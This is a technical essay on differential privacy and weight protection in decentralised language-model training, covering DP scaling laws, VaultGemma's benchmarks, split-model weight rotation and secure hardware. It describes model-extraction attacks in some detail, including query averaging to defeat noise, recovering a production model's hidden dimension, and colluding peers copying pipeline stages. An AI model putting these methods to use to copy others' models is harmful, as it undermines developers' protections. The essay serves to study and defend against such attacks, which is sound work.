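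The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information, including compilations, if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's trade-secret directive of the same year asks for "reasonable steps under the circumstances". Neither law requires a particular $\varepsilon$, but a documented privacy guarantee could help show that a peer had met the standard. Confidentiality agreements and access controls would count too. A peer that sent unprotected updates to its competitors might find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

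The agreement also needs to cover what recipients may do with the messages. US law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. EU law generally allows people to study something they have lawfully obtained, unless they have a valid duty not to. A rival that reconstructed a recipe from messages it received lawfully might rely on these rules if the contract didn't forbid such analysis. A contract can't restore secrecy once the information is generally known, though it can give the owner a claim for damages.

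## What the guarantee means for model weights

A developer may want to keep the trained model from its rivals, whether or not the training text is secret. A differential privacy guarantee for the text doesn't stop rivals from getting the model. Adding more noise to the messages wouldn't stop them either in a run like Covenant-72B, where every peer holds a full copy of the model.

### Why protecting the data doesn't hide the model

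The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets, not two models. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the extreme example of a training program that discards its data and sets every weight to zero. The weights are the same for every dataset, so $\varepsilon$ is 0, but an outsider can work them out from a few predictions.

Data-parallel training also requires every peer to have the current weights. In the one-parameter model that predicts $wx$, the gradient is $2x(wx - y)$, where $y$ is the true answer, so a peer can't calculate it without $w$. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) note in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that when large models are trained this way, each node stores a full copy, which exposes the model to anyone who joins.

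Each peer computes the next weights from the noisy messages. Because this step only post-processes those messages, a developer can publish the weights without further privacy loss for the training text, as Google did with VaultGemma. The guarantee does not imply that the weights are secret.

### Adding noise to the weights

One could instead treat the weights as the private data. Tramèr and colleagues suggested this in 2016 but left open how it would work and how much noise it would need. Their aim was to prevent an attacker from distinguishing between "closely neighboring model parameters".

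In the one-parameter model, adding enough noise to hide the weight makes the peer's gradient unreliable. Suppose an owner with $w = 1$ wants help from a peer whose example pairs $x = 3$ with the true answer 5. The peer knows only that $w$ lies between 0 and 2. To make any two possible values of $w$ hard to tell apart, with $\mu = 1$, the owner must add noise with a standard deviation of 2 before sending $w$. The correct gradient is $18w - 30 = -12$, but the noise in $w$ gives the peer's gradient a standard deviation of $18 \times 2 = 36$, so the peer's gradient has the wrong sign about 37% of the time.

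With noise of 0.02, the gradient is typically off by only 3%, but the peer then knows $w$ to within about 2%, and $\mu$ is 100. The owner could still claim to hide whether $w$ is 1.00 or 1.01, for which $\mu$ is 0.5, but a rival who wants to use the model doesn't care about that difference.

In this example, errors average out over many peers. If 900 peers each received a separately noised copy, their average gradient would have a standard deviation of only 1.2. But peers who pooled their copies could estimate $w$ to within about 0.07. Averaging gradients also works less well for a neural network, because a model with badly distorted weights makes new mistakes, and its gradient mostly corrects those.

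The noise required grows with the number of parameters. If each of 72.7 billion weights could vary by 2, the Euclidean distance between two possible models could be $2\sqrt{72.7 \times 10^9}$, or about 540,000. For $\mu = 1$, every weight would need noise with that standard deviation, and sending new weights each round would require even more.

### Imitation through queries

Even when an owner keeps the weights and only answers queries, customers can train their own model on the answers to copy its abilities, which researchers call model extraction. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of campaigns to copy Claude's abilities that involved more than 16 million interactions from about 24,000 accounts.

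An attacker can recover a simple model from a few exact answers. If the model predicts $wx + b$, two queries are enough to solve for $w$ and $b$. Adding independent noise to the answers only slows the attacker down. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) shows that for a linear model the attacker's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries reduce the typical error tenfold.

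A formal Gaussian guarantee for the model would require so much noise that the answers would be useless. Suppose each answer is one number between 0 and 1, so two possible models can differ by at most 1 on each query. Over 12,042 queries, the number used in one attack in the *Caliber* experiments, $\mu = 1$ requires adding noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12{,}042}$, or about 110, to each answer.

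Boundary differential privacy has a narrower aim and adds noise only to answers near the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to another, because many attackers look for that boundary. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) discusses an experiment in which the server flipped labels near the boundary 48% of the time. After 1,000 queries, the service was still about 90% accurate, while the attacker's copy was only 62% accurate.

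The protection weakens when queries are repeated. If the flips are independent, the majority answer after asking one query 2,500 times is right about 98% of the time. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports an attack that used repeated queries against this defence on three datasets. The extraction rate, which measures how closely the copied model matches the original, rose from 0.61–0.67 at 1,000 queries to 0.88 at 20,000. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) cites another attack that the defence can't stop unless the server stores its answers and reuses them.

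*Caliber* measures how much an attacker gains by repeating queries to an image classifier protected by noise. The owner added Gaussian noise to the classifier's scores until its accuracy fell from 64% to about 47%. A copy trained on one answer per image reached 50.0% accuracy. Averaging sixteen answers per image raised this to 60.4%, almost the same as the 60.5% reached without any defence. When the owner always used the same noise for the same image, sixteen repeats did not help the attacker, and the copy stayed at 50.3%.

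The noise also made a language model harder to copy. It lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 72.0% to 53.1%. Two smaller models trained on its answers became slightly worse, although a third still gained 2.3 percentage points, compared with 7.0 without noise. Customers whose accounts the model's owner had wrongly flagged would receive the same poor answers.

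Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least sixteen independent answers to cut the noise variance in one input's scores sixteenfold, whatever the method. This limit doesn't extend to copying the model, because an attacker can combine answers to many different inputs. The researchers write that a lower bound on the queries needed for extraction "remains open". An attacker can also get around fixed noise by sending slightly different versions of the same input.

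Protecting particular facts about a model can take less noise. A language model computes its scores for all tokens from a much shorter list of hidden numbers. If that list has two entries, the scores for three tokens always lie in one plane. An attacker can therefore find the length of the list, called the hidden dimension, by counting the independent directions in many sets of scores. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the hidden dimension and the last layer of commercial models.

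In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could defeat independent noise on the scores by averaging over about 40 repeats of a prompt. They propose computing the noise from the model's hidden state with a secret key, so a repeated prompt always gets the same noise. This version withstood more than 50 repeats in their tests. It is meant to conceal the model's hidden dimension, but a customer can still train an imitation on the answers.

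Structured noise can work better than independent noise if the owner knows the attacker's method. *Model Privacy* describes noise that leads an attacker who fits polynomials to choose one that is too complicated. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*, propose adjusting the noise to how much of the model a customer seems to have learned. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, use differential privacy tools to estimate what each query reveals. Instead of adding noise, they make the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read the answer, which can raise an attacker's computing effort up to a hundredfold.

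### Private adapters and experts

In a joint training run, a peer might share most of the model but keep an adapter (a small set of extra weights) private. The gradients it sends can still reveal information about the adapter, because each one depends on the adapter's weights.

Noise can limit this leak. If the peer clips its finished message to length $C$ and then adds Gaussian noise, changing its private text or its adapter moves the clipped message by at most $2C$. The limit on total leakage therefore covers both, but the peer needs as much noise as it would to hide its whole corpus.

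Noise calibrated to protect single sequences doesn't give the adapter comparable protection. Using a different adapter can change the gradients of all 192 sequences in a batch, which could move the sum of their clipped gradients by up to $384C$. If the noise has $\sigma = C$, the $\mu$ for telling the two adapters apart could be as high as 384 in a single step.

An expert is a part of a model that processes only some of the tokens. When parties keep their experts private, they exchange a different kind of message. In *PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025), each party keeps its own experts and the layers around them, and sends activations to another party when it needs that party's expert. The caller gets back results and gradients, so its position is similar to that of a customer querying a model. If an expert were a single matrix with 4,096 inputs and the caller saw its direct output, the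 caller could solve for every weight using the activations of 4,096 suitable tokens, or two sequences of 2,048. Real experts are nonlinear, and in PC-MoE the results often pass through more of the host's layers before the caller receives them, so an attacker would probably have to train an imitation instead.

Zhang, Ding and Low argue that the weights stay private because no party broadcasts them and each sees only a small part of the traffic. In their tests, however, the attacker tried to reconstruct the training text, and the reconstructions scored between 2.3 and 7.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-1. These scores are little evidence of whether someone could copy an expert from its answers. Eight parties reached an average accuracy of 40.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 38.6% when they trained alone and 40.9% when they pooled their data.

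### Splitting the model between peers

No Agora worker holds the full model, but the messages workers receive carry information about the other stages. If the peers before and after a stage collude, they see its inputs and outputs and can train a copy of it.

Noise on the activations would make imitation harder, but every later layer would receive the noise too. The closest tests here used image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers similar to an activation. *Can't Steal?* (2022) reports that Gaussian noise on these lists hindered copying but could badly degrade the encoder. In *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023), the noise harmed the original encoder more than the copy.

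A simpler attack is to leave the run and rejoin under new names until the attacker has held every stage. Long and colleagues, who work at Pluralis, counter this by changing the weights over time without changing what the whole model computes. Suppose stage 1 multiplies its input by 2 and stage 2 multiplies the result by 3, which gives 6 overall. The two stages share a random factor of 5, by which stage 1's multiplier is multiplied, giving 10, and stage 2's is divided, giving 0.6. A later factor of 0.5 changes them to 5 and 1.2, and the product is 6 each time. An attacker who copied stage 1 at the start and stage 2 at the end would get $2 \times 1.2 = 2.4$ instead of 6.

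Real stages use random matrices instead of single factors. These matrices are usually rotations, because rotations hardly increase rounding errors. The peers discard each matrix after using it. A new participant must wait for two changes before joining, because someone present for consecutive changes could undo the difference.

To assemble a working model, an attacker then needs every stage within three consecutive time steps. Long and colleagues estimate the probability over $T$ steps as roughly

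$$(T-2)(3pR)^S,$$

where $p$ is the attacker's share of all nodes, $R$ the number of copies of each stage and $S$ the number of stages. The approximation applies only when the result is small. For seven stages, as in Agora, with ten copies of each and 100,000 steps, an attacker with 0.1% of the nodes has a chance of about two in a million. With 1% of the nodes, their full formula makes success almost certain. It assumes that the system reassigns nodes at random in every step, so keeping each participant in one stage would lower the risk. Using more stages would also help.

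Changing the weights adds little overhead. In training, a change every 100 steps added 1.6% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use. When the model answered queries, a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the delay and 10% to GPU memory use. Training with rotations and the Muon optimiser matched the training of an unmodified model, whereas Covenant-72B used AdamW.

Long and colleagues also tested an attack that fine-tunes mismatched stages of a one-billion-parameter Llama model into a working model. It took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train from scratch. An attack that targets only the missing matrix between two stages might take less, because that matrix has about 4 million entries, compared with the model's billion weights. An attacker could calculate the matrix directly if the same inputs passed through at both times. In the small example, an input of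 7 leaves stage 1 as 14 at the start and 35 at the end, so the missing factor is 2.5. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical because the system can prevent repeated inputs.

Split training is more mature than this protection. Besides the Agora model, Pluralis had trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network by December 2025. At that time, according to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models. Long and colleagues tested the changing weights only in simulations on a single machine. They assume that most participants are honest and did not test side-channel attacks. They also warn that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for safety or switch the model off.

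### Secure hardware and encrypted computation

A peer can also train a model it can't read if the weights never leave a trusted execution environment. A secure aggregator isn't enough for this, because every peer's training chips must protect the weights throughout the run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trusted computing and AI, says such hardware can conceal a program along with its inputs and outputs, though "with important provisos".

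One problem with relying on a trusted execution environment to protect the weights is that the peer who wants to read them owns the machine. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted secret keys from Intel's SGX, a widely used trusted execution environment. In 2025 the TEE.fail attack recovered keys from newer Intel and AMD systems by recording the traffic between processor and memory. That attack requires physical access, which a peer has but a cloud customer doesn't. Chips with these protections are already on sale and can run large models much faster than encrypted computation can.

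Homomorphic encryption, which doesn't rely on the chip, lets a peer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In the one-parameter example, the peer would receive an encrypted $w$, compute an encrypted $18w - 30$ and send it back. The gradient would be exact, and the peer would learn nothing about $w$ without the key. The participants would have to split the key between them or give it to someone they trust, and enough colluding key holders could decrypt the model.

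Encrypted training is currently too slow for large models. If encryption made training a thousand times slower, as Capano and colleagues found it can, Agora's 40-day run would take about 110 years. Long and colleagues also rejected cryptographic methods because of their overhead at scale. Even if training were perfectly encrypted, others could imitate the finished model once its owners started selling its answers.

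## What the noise costs in model quality and compute

Gaussian noise makes every training step less accurate, which worsens the model. A developer can compensate mainly by using more text for each step, which requires more compute. The loss in quality and the extra compute are both large when training a model from scratch, and much smaller when fine-tuning an existing one.

### Noise and batch size

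Suppose each clipped gradient in a batch has a component of $0.1C$ in a useful direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of $C$. The useful components add up to $19.2C$ for 192 sequences and $1{,}920C$ for 19,200. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of $C$ in both cases, because it depends on the most one sequence can contribute, not the number of sequences.

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs by their noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size $B$. VaultGemma's ratio was $0.614/517{,}989$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. A Covenant-sized peer with a noise multiplier of 1 would have a ratio of $1/192$ for one local step, about 4,400 times as high.

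A larger batch also uses up the corpus in fewer steps. Let a peer have $N$ sequences, use each one $k$ times and assume that its rivals know the batches. For a total privacy parameter $\mu$, it needs $\sigma = C\sqrt{k}/\mu$, and it takes $T = kN/B$ steps. If every sequence contributes $sC$ in the same useful direction at every step, then over the whole run

$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T}}{kN\,sC} = \frac{1}{\mu\, s\sqrt{NB}}.$$

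The number of passes cancels out because each extra pass requires extra noise. Only more text, larger batches or weaker privacy lower the ratio. This is simplified, since real gradients change direction during training. But *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found that the noise accumulated over a run explained which batch sizes worked best in private fine-tuning. The usual rules for choosing a batch size failed when the number of passes was fixed.

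### Noise and model size

Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ entries has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For VaultGemma's billion parameters, that is $19{,}400C$ per step. The sum of the clipped gradients could reach $518{,}000C$ if they all pointed in the same direction, but if their average had a length of only $0.01C$, the noise would be almost four times as long as the sum.

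The noise's total length overstates the damage, because the noise spreads over all directions and training depends on only some of them. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this for a single layer. For an $n \times n$ weight matrix, the noise has a total length of $\sigma n$, but its strength in any one direction is at most about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 4{,}096$, these are $4{,}096\sigma$ and $128\sigma$. Gradients concentrate in a few directions. A gradient of length $200\sigma$ that lies in a single direction is about a twentieth as long as the noise, but it is stronger than the noise is in any one direction.

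Making a layer four times as wide doubles the noise in its strongest direction, while clipping keeps the signal the same. A learning rate tuned on a small model therefore doesn't suit a large one unless developers also match the ratio of noise to signal in each layer. Wang and colleagues matched these ratios to transfer learning rates between models of different widths, including versions of GPT-2, and got results at least as good as those from tuning each model separately.

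### Scaling laws for private pretraining

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. To find one for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. They tried 18 noise-batch ratios from $2^{-23}$ to $2^{-6}$, as well as zero, and three learning rates. They recorded the loss throughout runs of up to 128,000 steps, all with batches of 1,024 sequences. They then used a privacy accountant to calculate which combinations of $\varepsilon$, corpus size and batch size would give each noise-batch ratio, so they didn't need a separate run for every $\varepsilon$.

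Their main predictions interpolate between these measurements. They also fitted a formula, which gave largely consistent results:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{M^{0.47}} + \frac{b}{n^{0.12}} + c\, s(\bar\sigma)^{0.95} M^{0.07}, \qquad s(\bar\sigma) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ln\bar\sigma + 8)/1.6}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $M$ the number of parameters, $n$ the number of examples processed and $\bar\sigma$ the noise-batch ratio, while $E$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first three terms have the same form as in ordinary training. The last term adds the effect of noise through an S-shaped curve, $s$, which is close to 0 for weak noise and close to 1 for strong noise. VaultGemma's ratio gives $s = 0.03$, and the Covenant-sized step gives $s = 0.85$. Making the model ten times as large shrinks the second term by about two thirds but increases the noise term by 17%.

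The main advice is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. For $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, the best runs typically process 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 under the usual rule for training without privacy. Even at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, the best settings resemble those for $\varepsilon = 1$ more than those for ordinary training.

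More computing power helps only up to a point, which depends on the corpus and on $\varepsilon$. The table gives the lowest predicted loss for several cases, with the settings that reach it.

| Records | $\varepsilon$ | Lowest loss | Parameters | Batch size | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4 | 4.62 | 19 million | 23,000 | $8.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 1 million | 64 | 2.82 | 49 million | 190,000 | $3.2 \times 10^{20}$ |
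| 10 million | 4 | 2.81 | 49 million | 220,000 | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 10 million | 64 | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 | $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 100 million | 4 | 1.66 | 330 million | 880,000 | $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ |

In these cases, ten times as many records lower the loss as much as raising $\varepsilon$ from 4 to 64.

The method assumes that the actual batch size has little effect once the noise-batch ratio is fixed, but a check only partly supported this. At a ratio of $2^{-15}$, the smallest BERT model reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. The researchers could not explain the difference, but batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results. The predictions for very large batches are therefore less certain than they appear in the table.

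### How good VaultGemma is

Google used an extended version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which took roughly $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is about two thirds of the operations in Covenant-72B's main phase, though VaultGemma has only a seventieth as many parameters. Under the 20-token rule, the same amount of computation would have gone into training a model of about 50 billion parameters.

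The table compares *VaultGemma*'s scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy. The second column shows the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
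| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | near 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks doubtful because it is higher than Gemma 3's, even though GPT-2 does far worse on the easier version of the test. The HellaSwag comparison is also somewhat uncertain, because the technical report describes a test with no worked examples in the prompt, while Hugging Face's *vaultgemma 1b* page lists the same score for a test with ten.

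Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The scores broadly support this, although GPT-2 dates from 2019, six years before VaultGemma. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training data and design, not from noise.

The largest gap is on TriviaQA, as one would expect, because the guarantee limits what the model learns from any one sequence and many trivia facts appear in few places. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) also found that VaultGemma made more false claims than the Gemma models when writing encyclopedia articles (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*).

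In September 2025, Google called VaultGemma the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and it may still be. No larger run seems to have appeared by November 2026, when *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning can tolerate noise that would ruin training from scratch, because a pretrained model has already learned the language and needs only a modest adjustment. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library, Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. The method is also useful to companies. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a workflow for proprietary data, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential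 Privacy* (2026) applies private fine-tuning to code completion.

New facts are harder to teach than style or format. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 355 Wikipedia articles about science and AI that were not in its original training data, mixed with 20,000 randomly chosen articles. They asked it to write articles on the 355 topics and measured the percentage of its claims that the real articles supported.

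| Topics | Before fine-tuning | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 32.9 | 31.6 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| Science | 52.1 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 56.1 |

On science topics, where many of the concepts were probably already in the model's training data, private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of the improvement. On AI products that didn't exist before 2020, it kept a fifth at $\varepsilon = 16$ and none at $\varepsilon = 8$. The difference between $\varepsilon = 16$ and no noise was not statistically significant for the AI topics, but human reviewers also found fewer supported claims in the private model's articles. Fine-tuning with noise didn't noticeably damage what GPT-J had already learned.

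The private models often predicted text better than the non-private one, as measured by perplexity, but they made more false claims. A developer who checks only the loss could therefore conclude that the noise had not harmed the model.

GPT-J's fine-tuning changed only small LoRA adapters, which also suit training across organisations. *Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) estimates that a typical adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model has 168 million weights and fills about 670 megabytes per message. The paper also gives a 2,000-fold saving, but the saving calculated from these figures is about 42-fold. At the same $\sigma$, the noise vector for the adapter is about 6.5 times shorter than the one for the full model would be. All peers send the same entries, so secure aggregation works without a special rule for selecting them.

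Hiding a peer's whole dataset at $\mu = 1$ remains difficult even with an adapter, because the noise would be about 13,000 times as long as the accumulated update, compared with 270,000 times for a Covenant-sized model.

### Preference training

After pretraining, developers often train a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each pair's gradient is the gradient that makes the preferred answer more likely minus the one that makes the rejected answer more likely. If the two are (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the difference is (0, 0.4). Jiang and colleagues conjecture that this subtraction leaves a weaker signal under noise than ordinary fine-tuning does, especially early in training.

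A small gradient isn't a disadvantage by itself, because a peer can lower the clipping length and reduce the noise in proportion. The conjecture holds only if the differences from separate pairs are also less aligned with each other than ordinary gradients are.

The paper also proposes that the number of pairs each peer needs is proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2\Delta^2)$, where $d$ is the number of adapter weights and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the model separates the two answers in any pair. Halving $\varepsilon$ would then require four times as many pairs. But training normally starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero, so the formula would require infinitely many pairs at the start and needs a different measure of the margin.

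The experiment is inconclusive because it used a model with 16 million parameters and 120 preference pairs, and its results rose and fell irregularly as the noise increased. The stated $\varepsilon$ values also understate the total privacy loss, because the noise formula covers a single message and training took 50 rounds.

### What changes when peers train together

The main benefit of joint training under noise is pooling text. By the scaling laws, a peer with 10 million records can reach a loss of 2.81 on its own at $\varepsilon = 4$. Ten such peers together could reach 1.66 if their texts are similar. They would need 116 times as much computation in total as one peer training alone, or about twelve times as much each. The prediction also assumes that the noise is central or shared and that the batches are hidden. The gain is smaller if each peer adds the full noise itself or if the others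 know its batches.

Frequent local steps reduce this benefit because each step uses a small batch. A Covenant-sized peer that adds noise in all 30 local steps accumulates $\sqrt{30}$ times as much noise per round as one that adds it once. The peer could instead keep the model fixed for the round, compute all 5,760 clipped gradients on it and send their sum with noise added once. The guarantee would still cover single sequences, and the number of messages would stay the same.

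This change also lets peers share the noise through secure aggregation, because nobody updates a local model on private text before adding the others' noise. The table shows the noise-batch ratio of one update for twenty peers, with $\mu = 1$ for each use of a sequence.

| Sequences per peer in one update | Each peer adds full noise | Peers share the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | $1.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |
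| 5,760 | $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The lowest value is about seven times VaultGemma's. Its drawback is that the model gets about 4,600 updates over the run instead of 138,000 local steps. Without noise, so few updates would waste much of the computation, because adding examples beyond a certain batch size hardly improves a step. With noise, this setup is close to what McKenna and colleagues recommend. Their best runs typically took around 10,000 steps with batches of 10,000 to 100,000 sequences. However, their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody has shown that a 72.7-billion-parameter model would train well this way.

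Clipping each sequence separately also needs more memory. At 32 bits per entry, 192 separate gradients for a Covenant-sized model would fill 56 terabytes. A peer can avoid storing them all by clipping a few at a time and adding them to a running total. Google did this for VaultGemma and added a share of the noise to each partial sum, which was safe because outsiders never saw those sums. Clipping and adding noise take little arithmetic compared with the rest of training, but McKenna and colleagues caution that the efficiency of these steps needs more study when a model is split across machines.

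Splitting a model across machines also makes clipping harder, because no single machine can measure the length of a full gradient. Layer-wise clipping, which Wang and colleagues use, avoids this. In a model with seven stages like Agora's, each stage could clip its own part to $C/\sqrt{7}$, and the length of the whole gradient would never exceed $C$. If a Covenant-sized peer added noise in every local step, it would need about 10 quadrillion random numbers over the run, 30 times as many as with one noisy sum per round.

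### Sharing less

Organisations can also combine their work without exchanging thousands of messages. The Allen Institute for AI introduced one such method, FlexOlmo, in 2025. Each data owner trains its own expert alongside a fixed public model, and the developers later join the experts into one model.

An expert trained without noise can still reveal its owner's text to anyone who holds its weights. It may have memorised passages, and a rival can compare it with the public starting point to find substitute data or estimate the mixture. If the owner trains the expert with noise, the owner, like Google with VaultGemma, releases only the finished weights and can keep its batches and trial runs secret, so it needs much less noise for the same $\varepsilon$. But it can't use the other owners' text to enlarge its batches.

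*NoEsis* (Romijnders, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) combines separate adapters for each domain with a small shared set of trained prompt tokens. On code completion, the private system closed 84% of the accuracy gap between training without sharing and training without privacy. The shared tokens can still reveal what the records in a domain have in common.

Experts also make the noise problem worse within a single model, because each one learns from only part of the batch. If 6,400 records are spread evenly over 64 experts, each expert gets 100 records but as much noise as if it had received all 6,400. *RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) assigns each record to one expert for training and gives the experts their own clipping length and noise. Since a record can affect only one expert, updating all of them uses no more of the privacy budget than updating one. In fine-tuning tests on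 language tasks, this method scored up to 3.24 points higher than other private methods.

A third option is to share synthetic text. A peer privately fine-tunes a model on its corpus, has it write new documents and gives only those to the others. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the others can train on the documents as often as they like without further privacy loss, and the peer's batches stay hidden. The GPT-J experiment, in which a privately fine-tuned model wrote articles in much the same way, suggests that rare facts would probably be missing or wrong. Other developers would then train on the errors. The documents would also still show the corpus's topics and style, as the QuanText tests found for its mixture.

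If only a small part of a corpus is sensitive, the peer can limit the noise to that part. Suppose 1% of its text is patient letters and the rest is ordinary documentation. It could confine the letters to 46 of its 4,600 messages and add noise only to those messages, reducing the accumulated noise tenfold. The other 99% of the text would have no protection, so this doesn't suit a publisher whose archive is valuable as a whole. The method also depends on sorting the text correctly. A letter misfiled as documentation, or a copy of a password in an ordinary file, would go into messages without noise.
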